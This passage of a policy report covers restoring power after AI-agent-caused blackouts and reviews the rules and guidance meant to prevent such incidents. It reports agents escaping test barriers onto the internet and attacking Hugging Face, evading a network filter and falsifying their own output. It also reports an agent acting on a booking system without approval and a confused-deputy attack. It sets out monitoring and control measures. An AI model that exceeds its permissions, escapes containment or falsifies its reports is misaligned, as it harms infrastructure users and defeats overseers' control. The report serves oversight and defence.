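Restarting a dead grid takes longer still, because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers begin with a few that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants, and use them to start larger ones. They have to reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would shut the stations down again. Demand is also unusually high after a blackout, because heaters and refrigerators all come on together.

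Suppose engineers start with 200 megawatts and add at most 5% to what is already running in each ten-minute step. Reaching 20,000 megawatts takes 95 steps, or about 16 hours. If they build up four separate areas at the same time, each starting with 200 megawatts, they need about 11 hours plus the time to join the areas. This is why grid operators pay for stations in several places that can start without outside power.

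Spain took nearly 16 hours to restore its transmission network after the blackout of 28 April 2025, with help from France and Morocco. Most of the equipment was intact, and nobody was interfering with the restart. Under Britain's restoration standard, by the end of 2026 the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. An agent that was still changing settings could make any such timetable impossible to meet, so engineers would have to isolate the control systems before they began restoring power.

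Physical damage extends restoration from days to months or years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. A shared stock of spares helps if the units are compatible and someone has arranged the special vehicles needed to move them. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the grid, citing possible backdoors in foreign-made equipment and disruptions to its supply. Buying fewer foreign parts may reduce the risk of backdoors, but it could make spares scarcer until American factories expand.

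All this work depends on communications. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that CISA leads the effort to establish and restore emergency communications, and plans to expand priority telephone services over mobile networks and commercial satellites. The satellite links are more valuable in a long blackout, because priority on a mobile network doesn't help when the mast has no power.

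Preparation of this kind costs money every year, and most years bring no disaster. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it can still pay for itself, because damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life. In an example with invented figures, one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only $20 billion. Its total net gains overtake the first country's after eight years. The argument is much weaker if accidents turn out to be rare.

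### What households can do

Britain's Be Ready campaign advises households to keep a three-day supply of essentials. IBTimes UK's *UK Blackout Rumours Debunked* (2026) lists canned food, bottled water, a torch with spare batteries, charged phones and warm clothing, and advises against panic-buying. Households that rely on electrical medical equipment can join the Priority Services Register for extra help. Many gas cookers have electric ignition, so they may need a match or lighter. The EU has also promoted 72-hour supplies since 2025. According to Matthews, American advice also includes medication, cash and copies of important documents.

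Household supplies mainly reduce the demand on emergency services in the first days. A town of 100,000 people needs about 300,000 litres of drinking water a day at three litres each, or ten tankers of 30,000 litres. If 60% of residents have stored the three days' supply that official advice recommends, four tankers a day are enough until the fourth day, when the town needs all ten. Those four can go to hospitals and to people who couldn't afford to stock up. Britain's restoration standard allows five days, so a household could follow the advice and still run out before its power returned.

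If Britain had too little electricity but the grid was still working, the authorities could cut off areas in turn. Each postcode has a block letter, and they would announce when each block was due to lose power, so people could plan for the cuts. They can't do that in a sudden blackout.

False warnings can make preparation harder. After the outages of November 2026, viral posts claimed that the United States would shut down its grid for 90 days from 17 November. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* explains that the real event that day was a one-minute test of the national alert system. Some of the confusion came from FORTRESS America, a Pentagon programme to secure the armed forces' access to energy and other supplies. In Britain, a fake National Grid notice announced a blackout for 19 November. If enough people believe such a claim, they can empty the shops even if the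 power stays on. A battery-powered radio is a cheap protection against such rumours because it lets people hear official broadcasts when the internet is down.

### Britain, the EU, China and the incident channel

Britain gives each kind of emergency a lead department and brings ministers together in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms, known as COBR. The energy department would lead in a blackout, with technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, whether the cause was an AI agent, a storm or an enemy. If power, banks and telephones failed together, several departments would have a claim to lead, and the Cabinet Office would have to settle their priorities.

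Each EU member state leads its own response, and no EU agency could take command. A network of national cyber authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response to large incidents across borders. This arrangement suits countries with different laws, but a shared agent product could fail in all 27 member states at once, and its developer might then receive 27 different requests.

China's emergency plan treats cyber incidents as accidents, so an incident caused by an AI agent with no attacker behind it fits more naturally there than in the American system. Chinese officials have direct authority over the state-owned grid company, but this helps only if they know what is wrong, and a local manager may hesitate to report a failure that could end his career.

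If an agent crossed borders, these governments would need to talk to one another. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The United States calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. Neither country is publicly known to have used the channel for a real incident.

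The channel could help most with the dilemma in RAND's exercise, whether to treat China as the attacker or ask for its help. China would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so its actions would be better evidence than its denial. Suppose American officials think a Chinese attack and a rogue AI are equally likely, and they ask China to shut down certain servers on its territory. If China would agree 80% of the time when innocent and 20% of the time when guilty, its agreement should lower their estimate of the chance that China attacked from 50% to 20%. For this to work within hours, the two governments would have to agree beforehand what evidence such a request must contain and who on each side can act on it.

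## Which rules are meant to prevent such an emergency?

The United States has few binding rules about AI agents. Most of its measures are advice, promises or proposals, though some states have passed laws that bind AI developers, as has the EU.

To cause a long outage, an agent has to depart from its task or fall under an attacker's control, and it needs access to something important. The damage then has to reach many sites before anyone discovers it, and outlast the sites' reserves. A rule can help by preventing any one of these conditions.

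### Utilities and the rules they already have

An American utility's computer-security obligations depend on what it supplies. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow standards on access to their control systems, and regulators can fine them if they don't. Federal law requires waterworks that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their digital risks, but it doesn't set an equivalent standard for them to meet. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check computer security when they inspected waterworks, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two industry associations challenged it in court.

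EU rules are more uniform. The NIS 2 directive requires operators of essential services to manage their security risks and to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These rules predate the wide use of AI agents, but restricting access to equipment such as pump controllers works equally well against agents and people.

### The five-country guidance

The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published their first joint advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), at the start of May 2026. Its central advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The advice has no legal force, but in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the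 law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that it will raise compliance expectations and tells clients to keep records of how they reduce risks. After an outage, a court or regulator could ask why a company had ignored published advice.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
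| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A customer-service agent checks a component's permissions once and keeps trusting it after an attacker takes it over |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent that has to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
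| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one was at fault |

The structural example is a cascading failure within one organisation's software. The agencies don't discuss how it could affect the power or water supply.

Much of the practical advice concerns permissions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so that one agent can't pass for another, and the operator should refuse access to any agent that isn't on its register. For important actions, the agent should receive a credential that expires when the job is done. If an agent needs to change pump settings for ten minutes a day, a stolen temporary credential would work for less than 1% of the day, while a stolen permanent password would work at any hour. An attacker who controls the agent itself can still wait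 for the next credential, so the most dangerous actions also need a person's approval.

The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need that approval. The agencies specifically mention system resets and the deletion of important records. They also want operators to isolate high-risk agents from other systems and prevent these agents from writing to the logs. METR found in OpenAI's records that agents had falsified some of their own output, and blocking write access to the logs would help with this problem. New agents should start with little freedom and gain more only after they have worked safely, and the operator should be able to reverse their actions.

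The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks, and redundant agents to check one another's results. These checks help little if all the agents share a model. The guidance partly addresses this problem by recommending several independent monitoring systems, and by requiring a person as well as several agents to approve high-stakes actions.

A small waterworks may be unable to follow a document with more than 100 recommendations, but it doesn't need most of them if it follows the central one and keeps agents away from its pumps. Tasks that look harmless can still go wrong. In August 2026 an AI agent in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval, to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent couldn't reverse the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected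 actions* (2026). An operator should therefore judge even a trivial-sounding task by what the agent's account can change.

### NIST's work on agent security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that American companies often adopt voluntarily. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents, because the risks "may impact public safety" if left unchecked (CAISI, 2026). In February NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which plans industry-led standards, shared protocols and research into how agents prove their identity.

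The most developed part of this work concerns identity. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles drew on more than 600 responses to an earlier paper. Under these principles, operators should be able to trace each agent to whoever launched it, keep its access limited and temporary, and record its actions in a log the agent can't alter.

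The "confused deputy" attack illustrates the principles. A junior employee who isn't allowed to open a valve asks an agent that is, and the agent opens it. Limiting the agent's permissions isn't enough, because its job includes opening valves. The system also has to record whom the agent is acting for and check that person's rights. Fixed rules outside the model should determine whether the request is allowed, since a cleverly worded request might persuade the model to approve it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten principles.

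A second project would have more legal weight, because it adapts SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue from which American federal agencies must choose their security measures. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, which adapt the catalogue to different kinds of AI, including one for single agents and one for teams of agents. NIST began consulting on the project in August 2025. By early December 2026, the project's web page offered an outline for predictive AI but none for agents.

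NIST is also trying to establish common terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of 9 November. NIST renamed its projects in October, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

Companies are installing agents faster than NIST can write standards for them, but a rushed standard could lock in a poor method. In the meantime, utilities can give every agent a separate account with few permissions.

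### Ten practices for AI laboratories

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives voluntary advice to companies that train and test highly capable agents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Developers should let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that the developers monitor. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes further measures, such as decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches them and shutdown policies for when a monitor fails. Before restarting agents after an incident, a company should confirm that its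 barriers and alarms work, and its senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

The advice on restarting is closely relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet a day after tests resumed. A thorough check of the barriers might have revealed that route before the agents found it.

The agencies also define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. National Law Review lists unauthorised movement of physical equipment and unauthorised payments among the examples. American agencies and developers now have a common term for what happened in July, but the definition does not bind developers or other governments.

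A hijacked agent doesn't meet this definition, because an attacker instructed it. The distinction is reasonable for research but hard to apply in an emergency, when nobody may know yet whether an attacker was involved. The agencies ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, and to meet any legal duty to report to CISA. A company that isn't sure which kind of incident it has would do best to report it before classifying it.

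Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave an agent's victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the July attack supports it. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, which a developer can do only once it knows that its agents are responsible. Hugging Face noticed the break-in long before OpenAI did. Utilities therefore need their own alarms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST may expand the advice in later phases.

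### The White House accord and the pauses

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could stop some agents from escaping during training or tests if the companies keep to it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

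The accord still has some value. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't hold one, customers, investors and journalists have something definite to complain about. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive customers about their practices. A bigger weakness is that the developers of Chinese models didn't sign the accord. Those models powered most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators examined.

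The laboratories have also stopped some work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a network filter during training. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which, according to Reuters, hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

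A pause prevents the paused system from doing harm and gives engineers time to repair a known fault. But the company decides when to stop and restart, and a rival may use the time to catch up. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It still paused some work six months later, so a company may stop without a formal promise when the danger is concrete enough. Pauses are much less likely to prevent a failure that nobody has foreseen.

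### State laws

New York's RAISE Act applies to the largest developers of frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish their plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

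The length of New York's 72-hour reporting limit matters less than when it starts. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the July attack a day after finding evidence of it, well within the limit, but it had taken nine days to find that evidence. A reporting deadline doesn't address slow detection, though it could have helped with the German wiki, where OpenAI said nothing for weeks after it knew.

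Whether a company must report also depends on what the law counts as an incident. New York built on a Californian law that has been in force since January 2026. Under California's definitions, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the July attack injured nobody. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should also cover serious incidents that do no lasting harm.

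An Illinois law relies on audits. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its own safety plan, which the company has little reason to disclose. But an audit covers only one point in time, and agents can change with every new model. Auditors also need access to internal records. METR learned a great deal from six days with OpenAI's records, more than it would have learned from a questionnaire.

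AI companies and the Trump administration object that a different law in each state slows American developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single federal law would be simpler and could cover developers in every state. But striking down the state laws before Congress passes one would leave these companies with no general duty to report what their agents do.

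### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and for AI that operates essential services. Since August 2025, developers of systemic-risk models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

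A "serious incident" under the Act includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, because engineers usually restore power within days. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more useful for incidents involving agents. It gives developers two days to report a disruption of infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

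The other set of rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. These systems must have human oversight, keep logs and meet standards of accuracy and security. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU argued that the technical standards companies need weren't ready. That was a fair reason, but the rules for AI used in infrastructure will now take effect more than a year after those for developers.

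### Who can share a warning without being sued?

The Minnesota water attacks of July 2026 took place over two days, so a quick warning from the first victims might have helped the utilities attacked on the second. But a utility's lawyer may worry that the monitoring behind such a warning broke wiretapping law, that sharing information with competitors looks like collusion, or that a regulator will use the information as evidence.

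The 2015 information-sharing law removes most of these worries. It lets companies monitor their own networks for security purposes and protects them from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack according to its rules. It doesn't require companies to share anything, but it exempts such sharing from antitrust law and limits what regulators may do with the information.

The law first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. CNA reported on 12 November 2026 that the law was due to expire again in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies can still share warnings, but each will have to weigh the legal risk, perhaps during an attack. Repeated short extensions are better than a lapse, but they discourage companies from building automatic sharing systems that may soon lose their legal protection.

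Privacy groups have long worried that companies will hand their customers' data to the government. The law reduces this risk by requiring companies to remove personal details they know to be unrelated to the threat, but it lets each company judge what is related. A more important gap for agents is that Congress wrote the law for hostile activity and security flaws, so it may not clearly cover a utility that wants to warn others about a mistake by its own agent.

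According to CNA, the White House task force on AI discussed a broader approach on 12 November, including how infrastructure companies could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, also described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. The talks were about options and did not change anyone's legal position.

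Such protection could also shelter a careless company. Aviation offers one solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes an FAA penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for infrastructure could protect companies that promptly report near misses while still letting victims sue over an outage.

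### Should AI be the seventeenth sector?

In August 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the president add AI to the 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. Under CISA's four-part test, a new sector must consist of assets or systems that perform common functions, and its disruption must be capable of causing debilitating harm. Existing rules must also fail to manage the sector's risks, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that the status brings.

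ARI defines the AI sector broadly, as the developers, their data centres, the makers of specialised chips and the companies that deliver AI services. It argues that all four conditions hold, mainly because a handful of models now support many other services. Its best example of the danger is from July 2025, when an attacker slipped harmful instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI tool for programmers with 964,000 installations. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running and narrowly prevented a common-cause failure.

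The sector would get a lead federal agency and would be included in the national risk plan, which the government updates every two years. The government would identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. ARI also expects designation to bring AI companies under the pending federal rule on reporting cyber incidents.

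Designation wouldn't by itself make any security standard compulsory, so ARI also wants Congress to order an audit of AI data centres, covering buildings, computers and staff, and have CISA develop enforceable standards from the results. ARI warns that if many data centres disconnect at once during a disturbance, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise a region's power supply. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia disconnected almost simultaneously in July 2024 after a fault on a power line, though operators kept the grid stable.

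The government has turned down similar proposals. CISA suggested in 2022 that space systems and the bioeconomy might qualify as critical infrastructure sectors, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on infrastructure left them out. Officials said that a separate space sector made no sense because space was already part of so many others, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unique enough.

The reasoning about space is a problem for ARI, because much of its paper shows that AI, like space, is part of many other sectors. ARI replies that space already had regulators, whereas no authority manages AI's risks as a whole, and that other sectors don't face threats such as poisoned training data or stolen models. This reply is convincing for the companies that build and run large models, but less so for chip factories and power lines, which other agencies already oversee. A sector that excluded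 them would be easier to defend.

A bigger limitation is ARI's focus on attacks against AI systems. Designation could help the government find a shared weakness and warn everyone who depends on the affected systems, but it would do much less about an agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it. Designation would also require staff, and CISA has recently lost many employees.

### The Cantwell–Rounds programme

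Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, made a different proposal in a letter to Jay Clayton on 17 November 2026, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. They argue that AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. They cite a series of data breaches in Japan and the PHP flaws, which CNN reported could affect up to 70% of websites. They also mention a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without permission, but say this doesn't prove deliberate malice.

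The senators want the task force to bring companies, federal agencies and the national laboratories together around two priorities. The first is to use AI to protect existing systems. AI tools would look for flaws, write and test repairs, and block attacks on exposed systems until a permanent repair was ready. NIST would write guidance and develop ways to evaluate the tools, and CISA would help spread the tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large companies.

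Their second priority is to secure the agents that do this work, because an agent that can repair software can also introduce dangerous code or exceed its instructions. NIST would set standards for the agents' permissions, test environments and monitoring, and auditors would check whether organisations kept effective controls.

A "national cyber defense grand challenge" would test both priorities. It would build on Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress. Participants would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The senators want the challenge to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and having effective protection against it.

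They are right to measure time rather than the number of flaws found. If an organisation learns of λ serious flaws a month and takes an average of T months to fix each one, the average number of known but unfixed flaws is

λT.

If an organisation finds 50 new flaws a month and takes two months to fix each one, 100 are open at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 200 a month and repair times stay the same, the number rises to 400. To get back to 100, the organisation has to cut the repair time to about two weeks.

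Flaws are also harder to repair than to find. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Operators then have to test and install each repair, which the senators say can take weeks or months. Temporary shields could therefore help small utilities more than faster discovery, if someone installs them. For utilities without security staff, the programme would need to pay for people as well as software.

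The letter has no legal force. Under its proposal, the task force would write a plan setting out milestones, agency responsibilities, resources and any new powers it needs, so the money would have to come later. Congress could put parts of either proposal into the annual defence authorisation act. The 2021 act required CISA to review the list of sectors, which led to the test ARI now uses.

### Where each measure would break the chain

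Nearly all of these measures would make a failure less likely, contain it or reveal it sooner, and none is mainly meant to restore power or water.

| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Links it would cut |
|---|---|---|
| American grid standards; EU's NIS 2 | Binding on the operators they cover | Access to important systems; late discovery |
| Five-country guidance | Voluntary | Access; spread between agents |
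| NIST's agent standards | Voluntary; overlays for agents unfinished | Hijacking; access |
| Ten practices for laboratories | Voluntary | Agents departing from their task; late discovery |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Agents departing from their task |
| Laboratories' pauses | Each company's choice | Agents departing from their task |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Agents departing from their task; late warning to others |
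| Illinois' audit law | Binding on the developers it covers | Agents departing from their task |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Binding | Agents departing from their task; late warning to others |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Agents departing from their task; late discovery |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Sharing is optional; due to expire in December 2026 | Spread to similar sites |
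| Reporting without legal exposure | Under discussion | Late warning to others |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | Proposal | Failure of a shared supplier; late warning to others |
| Cantwell–Rounds programme | Proposal | An attacker's way in; hijacking |
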